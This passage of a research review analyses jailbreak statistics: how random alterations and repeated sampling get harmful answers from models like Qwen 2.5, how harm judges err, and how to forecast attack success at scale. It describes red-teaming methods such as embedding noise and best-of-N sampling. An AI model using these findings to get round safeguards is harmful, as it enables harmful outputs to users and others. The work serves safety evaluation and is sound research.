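Biroli took 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, made 100 altered copies of each, and drew 300 answers to each copy at temperature 1, for a total of 12 million answers per model. Only two models, the safety-trained 3B and 7B versions of Qwen 2.5, went through this full test. Three others (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and the Qwen 2.5 7B base model, which had no safety training) answered 100 requests, with 40 copies of each and 20 or 32 answers to each copy.

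Most of the copies had identical wording. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and Biroli added small random amounts to the embeddings of the request. Only someone who runs the model can do this, so it is a laboratory substitute for the text changes a chatbot user could make. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) reports that random noise deeper inside a model also weakens its refusals. As a control, Biroli gave the smaller Qwen model 100 requests with text changes like those of Hughes and colleagues. The same kind of formula fitted these results well, though with different numbers.

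The 300 answers per copy are there to reduce the effect of chance. If M is the number of answers to each copy and p is a copy's true success probability, then the measured success rates differ from copy to copy with

variance of measured rates = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / M

The first term comes from real differences between copies and the second from the random draw of answers. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives this formula for a test with eight answers to each prompt. Suppose half of a request's copies never work and the other half work 10 percent of the time. Real differences then account for 5 percent of the variance with one answer per copy, 31 percent with eight, and 94 percent with 300.

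Tests unrelated to safety face the same problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) alters the questions in ordinary benchmarks and treats its estimate of the effect as an upper bound. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34 percent of the variation in answers to differences between one model's answers to the same prompt, and warns that this variation can look like an effect of the prompt when a test takes only one sample per prompt.

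### A barrier for the request and a barrier for the copy

In Biroli's model, the success probability of one copy is

p = min(1, exp(−a − h / T))

where T is the temperature. The number a is a barrier that belongs to the request and is the same for all its copies. The number h is a barrier that belongs to the copy and is never below zero. Raising either one makes harmful answers rarer. (The "min" only keeps p from going above 1.)

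The form comes from chemistry, where heat helps molecules get over an energy barrier. The copy's barrier works the same way, because raising the temperature makes h / T smaller. The request's barrier is more like a narrow gap, which heat doesn't widen.

For a typical request to the larger Qwen model, a is 2.14. If one copy of it succeeds 5 percent of the time at T = 1, h must be about 0.86. At T = 0.5 the copy's term doubles to 1.71 and p falls from 0.05 to 0.021. At T = 2 the term halves to 0.43 and p rises to 0.077. No temperature can raise p above exp(−2.14), or 0.118.

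A simpler law would have temperature act on the whole barrier, so that p at temperature T is the value at T = 1 raised to the power 1/T. The two laws soon diverge:

| Temperature | p with two barriers | p with the simpler law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 22.4% |

When p is small, the two-option model of refusing and complying gives nearly the same results as the simpler law (0.28 percent at T = 0.5, for example). If Biroli is right, the two-option model exaggerates how much temperature matters for weak jailbreaks.

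Copies of the same request can differ greatly. Biroli assumes that h follows an exponential distribution, so low values are the most common but a few copies have much higher ones. For a typical request to the larger Qwen model, the average h is about 8. The median copy then succeeds about once in 2,300 answers at T = 1, while the best tenth of copies succeed at least 5 percent of the time.

The fitted barriers also differ between models:

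| Model | Typical a | Highest possible p, exp(−a) | Average h for a typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 0.56 | 57% | 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, safety-trained | 2.14 | 12% | 8.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, safety-trained | 1.81 | 16% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 63% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.68 | 7% | 0.40 |

Further training raised both barriers, as the first two rows show. Gemma's resistance comes almost entirely from the request's barrier, so one copy works about as badly as another. Llama's comes from the copy's barrier, so the choice of copy matters a lot.

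These contrasts depend on how much noise Biroli added. Biroli used different strengths for different models, adjusting the noise until the median request succeeded in about 1 to 5 percent of attempts on the safety-trained ones. In the smaller Qwen model, doubling the noise from the weakest setting lowered a from 5.00 to 1.66. A request's barrier a therefore depends on the kind and strength of alteration, and the five rows are a poor guide to which model is safest in general.

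### Measuring the same weakness twice

A stable weakness should show up again in new copies and new answers. Biroli had a second, independent set of attempts on the two main Qwen models, collected to study how success grows over thousands of attempts. It contained 10,000 copies of each request, with one answer to each copy. For every request in each set, Biroli calculated a combined barrier, which is minus the logarithm of the average success rate over the request's copies. The correlation between the barriers from the two sets was 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger one.

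The correlation is probably lower for the smaller model partly because its requests differed less in difficulty. A request one standard deviation harder than average had a success rate lower by a factor of about 1.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. The same amount of measurement noise lowers a correlation more when the true differences are small.

To test whether a single copy has a stable success probability, which averages over many copies can't show, Biroli randomly split the answers to each copy into two halves and compared their success rates, after removing the differences between requests. If all copies of a request had been equally likely to succeed, the two rates would have been unrelated. Instead, the results imply that about 90 percent of the variation between copies in the smaller Qwen model, and 96 percent in the larger one, came from real differences between the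 copies. This is strong evidence that a fixed copy has a fixed probability of success, at least within one run of the experiment.

### Predicting success before the answer begins

A copy's success probability should also be predictable from the model's internal state before it writes anything, because the copy is complete by then. Biroli recorded the smaller Qwen model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and fitted a linear formula to predict how much better or worse a copy would do than other copies of the same request. On requests left out of the fitting, the formula explained 69 percent of the variation in the log success rate. The test used 60 requests and 1,000 answers per copy.

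Howard and colleagues had already shown that a linear formula can separate prompts that a model refuses from those it answers. Biroli's readout addresses a harder problem, because the prompts it compares are all slightly different versions of one harmful request.

With fewer answers per copy, the measured success rates are noisier, and no readout can predict the noise. Biroli therefore compared the readout with the most that any readout could have explained:

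| Model | Answers per copy | R² of the readout | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 300 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 300 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 20 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The result for Gemma is weak even after allowing for noise. That fits the two-barrier account, in which Gemma's copies hardly differ, so there is little for the readout to explain. In all five models the readout explained nothing at the input layer and did best 80 to 95 percent of the way through the network. The readout can therefore predict a copy's chance of success only after the model has processed the copy, which means it isn't detecting the noise itself.

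Park and colleagues found a similar relationship when they changed the system prompt of two Llama 2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the internal state's position along the refusal direction correlated with the jailbreak's success rate at 0.95 to 0.98, depending on the layer. Their p-values are consistent with correlations computed from only about five points, so the exact figures matter less than the agreement with Biroli's result.

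A readout can predict success without reflecting what causes it. To test for a causal link, Biroli slightly changed the noise in four copies of each of 30 requests. When the change raised the readout by about one standard deviation, the success rate rose from 5.6 to 16.4 percent. When it lowered the readout by slightly more than that, the rate fell to 2.2 percent. Random changes of similar or larger size left the rate near 6 percent.

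These averages leave out a few copies that ended up in an extreme internal state, in which one judge flagged most answers and the other almost none. If Biroli includes them, the fall in the average disappears, so the evidence for the upward change is firmer than the evidence for the fall. Pushing the internal state along the readout's direction also changed the success rate, but a push of natural size had only about a thirtieth of the expected effect. The readout seems to be a good indicator of what a copy does to the model, but not the whole mechanism.

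### Predicting other temperatures

Biroli repeated the experiment on 100 requests to the smaller Qwen model at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, using the same copies as at temperature 1. The typical a stayed about the same, while the copy's term changed in proportion to 1/T, as the formula requires. When the formula was used to predict these results from the temperature-1 data alone, the simpler law's errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times as large as the formula's, because the simpler law overstated the effect of both raising and lowering the temperature.

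Biroli estimated a before looking at the other temperatures, so an extra adjustable number can't explain the better predictions. But any rule that made p less sensitive to temperature would probably have predicted better than the simpler law, so the comparison is stronger evidence for a weak effect of temperature than for two barriers.

The part that temperature doesn't affect may have a less exotic explanation. The formula multiplies exp(−a) by exp(−h / T). The probability of success is also a product of two factors, the chance that the model doesn't refuse and the chance that its answer is harmful if it doesn't refuse. Beyer and colleagues found that optimizing a prompt mostly changes the first chance rather than the second. If the same is true of Biroli's copies, h might measure the tendency to refuse, and a the difficulty of producing something harmful once the model has begun to comply.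 Biroli doesn't propose this reading, and testing it would require separate labels for refusals and for harmless attempts to comply.

The formula fails at temperature zero. As T approaches zero, h / T grows without limit for every copy with a barrier above zero, so p goes to zero and the model should refuse all of these copies. When Hughes and colleagues replayed prompts at temperature zero, only some fit this pattern, and others nearly always worked.

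For the same reason, the formula can't describe a jailbreak that becomes more reliable as the temperature falls, which happens in the two-option model whenever compliance is the more likely choice. Chen and colleagues saw a slight effect of this kind in one of their strong bypasses of reasoning models. Biroli's formula is better for weak jailbreaks between temperatures 0.5 and 1.5, the only range tested, so the 7.7 percent in the example at T = 2 is an extrapolation. The two-option model is better for strong jailbreaks and for greedy decoding.

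### What the judges counted as harmful

The correlations, the readout and the temperature results all depend on labels from Granite Guardian, a 2-billion-parameter judge. Biroli also had the HarmBench classifier, a 13-billion-parameter judge, label the same 12 million answers from the smaller Qwen model. Granite flagged 4.4 percent of them and HarmBench 0.3 percent.

To find out which was closer to the truth, Biroli read 500 answers from the run with 10,000 copies per request, without seeing the judges' verdicts. An answer counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in degraded form. Biroli set aside 37 unclear cases.

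| Judges' verdict | Answers in the run | Harmful answers in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged it | 5,092 | 84 of 96 |
| Only Granite, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 |
| Only Granite, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 |
| Only HarmBench | 6,118 | 61 of 84 |
| Neither flagged it | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 |

After adjusting for the size of each group, only 14 percent of the answers Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79 percent of those HarmBench flagged. Biroli adds that Granite caught 85 percent of the harmful answers and HarmBench caught 30 percent, but these percentages count only harmful answers that at least one judge flagged.

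If 3 percent of the unflagged answers were harmful, as the last row suggests, the judges missed about 120,000 harmful answers, roughly four times the 29,000 they caught between them. The estimate depends on three answers in a sample of 96, but even the lower end of its confidence interval, about 1 percent, would mean they missed around 40,000, still more than they caught. So Granite's overall rate of 4.4 percent may be close to the true share of harmful answers, even though it flagged mostly the wrong ones.

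An independent audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety*, suggests that such poor precision is not unusual. A different judge flagged 6,642 answers as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437 of them, or 22 percent. The HarmBench classifier's good result may not carry over to other models either. On a balanced set of answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain harmful requests, it was right only 45 percent of the time.

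Errors on this scale weaken the evidence for stability. A correlation of 0.96 could reflect either a real weakness or a judge's consistent mistakes about the same requests. False flags may also have affected the temperature results. If they depend less on temperature than real successes do, they would make the measured rate less sensitive to temperature, as Biroli observed. Biroli estimated a uniform false-flag rate of only 0.3 percent for the smaller Qwen model, which would matter little. But the audit showed that the errors aren't uniform, since almost everything Granite flagged on the 20 hardest requests was a mistake.

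Some of the results hold when HarmBench replaces Granite as the judge. The barriers kept the same general distribution across requests, although the typical success rate fell from about 4.6 to 0.15 percent. Lowering the readout still reduced success by HarmBench's labels, from 0.73 to 0.14 percent. Raising it by a much larger amount increased the rate to only 1.8 percent by HarmBench's labels, compared with 38 percent by Granite's, so many of the extra successes in Granite's count may be false. It is fairly certain that copies differ in a stable way, but the size of the barriers is uncertain.

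### How much is luck

Hughes and colleagues concluded from their replays that repeated attempts exploit randomness without finding reliable patterns. Biroli's formula can be used to estimate how much of a success is luck. An average copy of the typical request to the larger Qwen model works 1.3 percent of the time at temperature 1. If someone sends many copies once each and keeps one that works, that copy is expected, under the formula, to work 6.2 percent of the time when replayed. The best tenth of copies produce about 62 percent of all successes.

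The kept copy is therefore nearly five times as likely to succeed as an average one, but it still fails 94 times in 100. In this case, both the random choice of copy and the random draw of words helped cause the single success. Anyone who looked only at the replays would call that success a fluke and miss the copy's contribution. The request's average success rate and each copy's own rate stay fixed.

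These numbers are rough because Biroli couldn't measure the sharp ceiling on p that the formula implies, and instead fitted the data with a smooth curve that has no ceiling below 1. The numbers are also well below the replay rates of 15 to 46 percent that Hughes and colleagues found for text, though that study used different models and alterations.

Other methods may depend more on fresh draws. Beyer and colleagues found that most of the optimization attacks they tested failed to improve their prompts, and they suspect that PAIR succeeds mainly because each new version of the prompt gives it another chance at a harmful answer. Biroli's split between altered copies of a prompt and repeated draws of the answer applies only when the alterations are random and independent, so it can't show how much methods that learn from earlier attempts depend on fresh draws.

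Another limitation is that all five models are open models from 2024. Biroli could not test the largest commercial models, partly because their terms of service forbid it. Every answer also stopped after 96 tokens, which is often too few for a reasoning model to finish thinking and begin its reply.

Nguyen and colleagues left open how many of the extra successes from repeated sampling are judges' mistakes. In Biroli's audit, the share of mistakes depends on the request. On the 20 hardest requests, nearly all the successes that Granite alone reported were errors. But when both judges flagged an answer, it was harmful seven times out of eight, and in those cases repeated sampling had found something the model would really do.

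## Forecasting thousands of attempts from a few hundred

If a model's weaknesses are stable, a small test should predict the result of a much larger one, even though nobody can predict a single answer. Developers need such predictions because they test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and then release it to people who send billions a day. Even OpenAI's simulations of real use become imprecise when a behavior is rare enough, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

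*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting model behavior at larger scales than those tested. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows a given behavior. When the query is a jailbreak prompt and the behavior is a harmful answer, this is the per-attempt success probability p.

### Predicting the worst of 100,000 queries

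A query with a p of one in 100,000 will almost certainly pass a test that samples one answer to it. But if testers can measure p itself, they can rank the queries by p and see how the highest values rise as they test more queries. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest p tends to shrink toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 percent have a p of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1 percent have a p of at least 10^−5. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, the highest p should be about one in 15,000 among 10,000 queries (an exponent of 4.17) and about one in 3,000 among 100,000 queries (an exponent of 3.47). The highest p among 100,000 queries after release would then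 be more than 30 times the highest p in the test.

The researchers convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one.

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse write 100,000 queries. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these and predicted the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models. To avoid sampling enormous numbers of answers, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities.

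The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so forecasts outside that range must often have been off by a factor of a thousand or more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line through the top ten scores.

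A smaller experiment is closer to ordinary jailbreaking. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key word. Their forecasts of the highest p were off by 0.17 on average, and in 75 percent of cases they correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half.

The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the size of the test. The test queries always came from the same source as the later ones, so the forecasts don't cover an attacker who invents a new kind of prompt. The method also depends heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more precise estimates of individual probabilities could improve the forecasts.

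### A success curve that slows down

Jones and colleagues predict the worst query in a large collection. For someone who keeps trying the same requests, the relevant figure is the share of a fixed list that has broken after N attempts each. Hughes and colleagues found that this success rate, S, roughly follows a power law:

−log(S) = a × N^(−b)

When S is close to 1, −log(S) nearly equals the share of requests that remain unbroken, and that share falls by a constant factor each time N grows tenfold.

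The researchers used the results of 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate of their text search after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. For images and speech, they predicted the success rate after 7,200 attempts, with average errors of 6.3 and 2.5 points. The average error across all three was 4.6 points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. On GPT-4o, the success rate seemed to rise slightly faster than it would under a power law. The forecasts may also have benefited from later data, because the researchers estimated the early part of the curve by resampling each request's record of attempts, which could extend past the first 1,000.

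A power law is surprising here because, if a single request has a fixed probability p of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the data from Hughes and colleagues and found that each request did follow an exponential curve. The power law appeared only in the average across requests.

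Two requests are enough to show how this happens. The table gives the chance that each one is still unbroken.

| Attempts | Request with p = 0.1 | Request with p = 0.001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 99% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 90% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 37% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.005% | 0.002% |

Between 10 and 1,000 attempts the average falls slowly, because the easy request already contributes almost nothing to it and the hard request's contribution has barely begun to shrink. After 1,000 attempts the average falls sharply, because the list has no harder request to slow the decline. A longer list with some much harder requests would prolong the slow decline.

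### From a Beta distribution to a power law

The Beta distribution is a standard description of how a probability varies between 0 and 1. It makes the density of requests at p proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1), where α and β are positive numbers that set its shape. To find the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts, one averages (1 − p)^N over this distribution. The extra factor only turns β into β + N, so the integral has a simple form:

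share unbroken = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) ≈ C × N^(−α)

Here B is the beta function, which makes the density add up to 1, and C is a constant that depends on α and β. The result is a power law with exponent α. In the simplest case, α = β = 1, all values of p are equally common and the share is exactly 1/(N + 1).

The exponent depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. The requests still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with a p below about 1/N, and in a Beta distribution the share of requests with a p below a small value x is proportional to x^α. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, for example, the average p is 9.1 percent, and about 26 percent of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts, 11 percent after 1,000 and 4 percent after 10,000.

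The slowness of this curve is evidence of a stable weakness. If each request got a new p from the same distribution before every attempt, every attempt would have a 9.1 percent chance of success regardless of the request's history, and only about one request in 14,000 would fail 100 times in a row. The actual figure is 26 percent because a request with a low chance of success keeps that low chance on every attempt.

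The power law is not enough to identify the exact distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density near zero behaves like p^(b−1). Many distributions meet this condition, since it doesn't restrict their shape away from zero.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the Beta distribution into a forecasting method. They made 100 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, estimated α from the number of successes per request, and extended the curve from n attempts to N:

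share unbroken after N = (share unbroken after n) × (n / N)^α

If α is 0.4 and 20 percent of requests remain after 100 attempts, about 8 percent should remain after 1,000.

Across 12 combinations of attack method, target model and judge, the predicted success rates after 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simple baseline was off by 12.04 points, but it was easy to beat because it assumed that any request with no success in 100 attempts would never succeed. In half of the combinations, the true rate was above 97 percent, which left little room for a forecast to be too high. The hardest case was a search through altered copies of each request on GPT-4.1 mini, where the prediction based on one judge's labels was 82.5 percent and the actual rate was 88.6 percent.

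Feng and colleagues also found that one attack method could succeed less often than another on the first attempt but overtake it by the fifteenth. The single-attempt success rate is the average p, while the later part of the curve depends on the hardest requests. They warn that α and β are specific to the attack and the list of requests, so a different list needs a new fit.

### Exponential growth or a rising exponent

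Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that success can grow faster than a power law predicts. They sampled many answers to harmful requests, with and without jailbreak text added by an automated method. Without the added text, success grew slowly with more attempts. With it, the share of requests still unbroken fell exponentially in mid-sized models such as Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 32B, although one of OpenAI's GPT models still followed a power law.

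Their simplest explanation is that the curve's shape depends on the safest requests on the list. Requests with a p arbitrarily close to zero slow the curve down at every scale. But if every request has a p of at least some floor m, the share unbroken after N attempts can't be higher than (1 − m)^N. For Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers put the floor at about zero without the jailbreak text and about 0.1 with it. At 0.1, at most 35 percent of requests survive 10 attempts and at most 0.1 percent survive 66. The researchers also build a model from the physics of disordered magnets, in which a weak outside field gives a power law and a strong one gives exponential growth. This shows that one mechanism could produce both, but the comparison with real language models is only qualitative.

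Biroli disputes both the fixed power law and the general case for exponential growth. In the run with 10,000 altered copies of each request, the exponent kept rising on the larger of the two Qwen models. Ten times as many attempts would cut the unbroken share to about a half if the exponent were 0.33, and to about an eighth if it were 0.89.

| Attempts | Exponent, Granite labels | Exponent, HarmBench labels | Biroli's law, HarmBench labels |
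|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

With a Beta distribution, the exponent also rises at first, but it levels off at α once N is much larger than β. Under Biroli's law, which follows from the barriers he assigns to requests and copies, the logarithm of a request's average p roughly follows a bell curve. Very hard requests are then rarer than in any Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising slowly.

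Biroli fitted each law to results for up to 100 copies, then used it to predict the share of requests that would still be unbroken after up to 10,000 copies. The table shows the factor by which each law's forecasts were typically off.

| Model and judge | Biroli's law | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
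| Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, HarmBench | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Biroli's law does best in every row, but it was fitted to 30,000 answers per request, more than the 10,000 attempts it predicted. This is a good test of the law, but it doesn't reduce the number of answers a tester has to sample. Feng and colleagues needed only 100 answers per request.

The two studies also measure error differently. If 2 percent of requests remain unbroken and the forecast is 4 percent, Biroli would count the error as a factor of two, while Feng and colleagues would count it as two percentage points. The Beta distribution can therefore estimate an overall success rate accurately enough and still be wrong about the hardest requests. On the smaller Qwen model with Granite's labels, the two laws were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and differed only when less than 0.1 percent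 of the list remained unbroken, which is less than half a request.

As a harder test, Biroli fitted the laws to a random half of the requests and predicted the results for the other half. With the HarmBench labels, or when both judges had to agree, his law was off by 5 to 16 percent on average and the Beta distribution by 27 to 61 percent. These results are better evidence of a stable distribution than forecasts for the same requests, because the fit also held for new requests from the same source.

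### The last request on the list

Biroli attributes the exponential stretch in his own data to the length of the list. On any finite list, one request is the hardest. Once N is well above 1/p for that request, nearly all the others have broken and the average is

share unbroken ≈ (1 − p)^N / P

where P is the number of requests. This is an exponential curve, as in the last rows of the two-request table. Schaeffer and colleagues had made a similar observation about Llama 3 8B, whose success rate rose faster than a power law. Every request had broken within the allowed number of attempts, so the list contained no very hard ones to slow the curve.

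If the length of the list is responsible, a longer list should delay the exponential stretch. Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets of different sizes from the 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its own hardest request began to dominate, and larger subsets followed it for longer, as expected.

The point at which the exponential stretch appears to begin depends on the judge. With Granite's labels, the hardest request to the smaller Qwen model seemed to succeed about once in 111 attempts, so the stretch began early. But nearly all of Granite's flags on the hardest requests were mistakes, which it made on about 1.4 percent of answers. If a judge makes such mistakes on every request, this sets a minimum for the measured p, and the curve becomes exponential even if the model never complies. With the HarmBench labels, 10,000 attempts were too few to reach the exponential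 stretch, which should begin at around 20,000 according to Biroli's law.

This explains Biroli's data convincingly, but it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues, who sampled repeated answers to prompts with optimized text. Biroli sent random alterations and says his model doesn't describe optimized attacks. A strong jailbreak could plausibly give every request on a list a substantial p, and the curve would then be exponential from early on. The judge's mistakes probably don't explain a floor as high as 0.1, because the same judge found almost no harm without the jailbreak text, although it could have made more mistakes on the odd answers that such text sometimes produces.

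Repeating the experiment of Halder and colleagues on lists of, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 requests would show which explanation is right. If the exponential stretch starts later on the longer lists, the limited length of the list is the cause, but if it starts after the same number of attempts on all three, the jailbreak leaves no request safe. People would also have to read the flagged answers to the hardest requests, because a judge that occasionally flags harmless answers would produce the same pattern as a jailbreak that occasionally works on every request.

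Choosing between the Beta distribution and Biroli's law is harder, because they differ most for requests that almost never break. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how common such requests can be. They sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully under greedy decoding, and answered 74.0 percent harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 percent, so about 82 percent never broke.

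Ten thousand failures are compatible with any p up to about 0.03 percent, so we can't tell from these data how p is distributed among the unbroken requests. The data may also overstate the number of successes, because a judge's mistakes add up over so many answers.

Some lists may not fit either law. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found some requests that succeeded on nearly every attempt and many that rarely did, and had to add a group of requests with p = 0 to the Beta distribution. With that group included, the success curve levels off below 100 percent. Ordinary sampling gives every token some chance, so p = 0 presumably stands for a probability too small to measure.

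### A predictable total from unreliable prompts

An accurate forecast is good evidence that the probabilities have a stable distribution, but it doesn't show that any one prompt works reliably. In the Beta example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, 96 percent of requests break within 10,000 attempts, yet fewer than 2 percent have a p above one half. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the same kind of distribution to predict how often all N attempts on a request succeed. That share is the average of p^N, whereas the share of requests that break at least once is one minus the average of (1 − p)^N. In the Beta example, about one request in 4,300 would break ten times out of ten.

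In the searches by Hughes and colleagues and by Biroli, each attempt uses a new altered copy of the prompt, so p isn't the probability for a fixed prompt. The curve is the same whether every copy works occasionally or a few copies work every time, so forecasting it can't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires replaying the same copy, and at temperature 1 most of the replays by Hughes and colleagues failed.

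Jones and colleagues also saw that when many different queries each got a single answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even though no individual query was likely to produce one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63 percent.

A precise measurement of how likely one prompt is to get a harmful answer may not apply to a slightly different wording. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites of a request, with no attempt to get around the model's safeguards, could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. But they could use the probabilities from one set of queries to predict the average and highest probabilities among new ones. So a developer can estimate how many requests on a list will get harmful answers without knowing which wordings will produce them.

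## Identically trained models that fail on different prompts

A forecast of how often jailbreaks will succeed holds only for the model that was tested. Developers replace their models regularly, and because training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order, two runs on the same data produce different models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two such models have the same weaknesses. The models share many of them, but retraining on the same data changes which prompts work, and also changing the dataset adds a much smaller change.

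### 150 models from 25 datasets

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of models that have had only pretraining, the first round of training on a very large dataset. For each of 25 datasets, the collection has three one-billion-parameter models that differ only in their pretraining seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers then gave each of these 75 base models post-training, the later round that teaches a model to refuse. They did this twice for each model, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

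Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public test sets 20 times at temperature 1, for a total of about 9.6 million answers across all models. The judge WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A prompt's non-refusal rate is the share of its coherent answers that are not refusals. This includes harmless answers, so the rate can be higher than the success probability p. A model's profile is the list of its non-refusal rates for all the prompts.

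Siblings here are models from the same pretraining run that differ only in their post-training seed. The researchers compared profiles between siblings, between models from different runs on the same data, and between models trained on different data. They used correlation, which ignores differences in the overall compliance rate. If one model complied 5 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, their profiles would still have a correlation of 1.

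### Removing the noise of the draw

With only 20 answers per prompt, even two copies of one model would get different measured rates. To allow for this, Chang and colleagues first measured how well each model agreed with itself. They calculated every prompt's rate once from the ten odd-numbered answers and once from the ten even-numbered ones, and correlated the two lists. If that correlation is h, then

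reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

This estimates how well two full sets of 20 answers from the same model would agree, which is better than two sets of ten. For models A and B whose measured profiles have a correlation of r,

corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose h is 0.8 for both models. The reliability of each is then 1.6 / 1.8, or 0.89. If the two measured profiles have a correlation of 0.8, the corrected figure is 0.8 / 0.89, or 0.90, so the models really differ somewhat. If the measured correlation is 0.89, the corrected figure is 1, because the two models' profiles correlate as strongly as repeated measurements of the same model would.

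The real reliabilities were higher, at around 0.945 for twelve models trained on the main dataset:

| Pair of models | Measured correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model and same post-training seed, trained twice | 0.945 | 0.9999 |
| Siblings | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Different pretraining runs on the same data | 0.767 | 0.811 |

The first row is the best evidence that randomly sampling words only adds noise to a stable profile. The researchers repeated the post-training of these models with the same seeds, changing only how they divided the work among the GPUs. The measured profiles differed no more than profiles measured from two sets of one model's answers would. Biroli had split the answers in half and reached a similar conclusion about altered copies of a prompt.

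The correction removes only errors that vary from one answer to the next, so the judge's consistent mistakes stay in the profile.

### How much siblings and separate runs agree

Across all 25 datasets, the results were:

| | Siblings | Different runs, same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation of profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Prompts with a rate of at least 90% on one model that also reach 90% on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
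| Rate on the second model, relative to the first, for the first model's most effective tenth of prompts | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Leads of 10 to 20 points between two jailbreak templates that reverse on the other model | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the dataset as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order by correlation for every dataset.

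The paper's title overstates the difference. A correlation of 0.811 is high, and the prompts that worked best on one model worked 93 percent as often on a model from another run. But any two models will agree to some extent, because some jailbreaks are stronger than others and, as Hughes and colleagues also found, some requests are easier. Chang and colleagues could remove this shared part for 1,212 of the prompts, which combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates (fixed texts that people wrote to surround a request), by subtracting the average effect of each template and each request. The correlation was then still 0.946 for siblings but only 0.421 for different runs on the same data, so which particular combinations work depends largely on the run.

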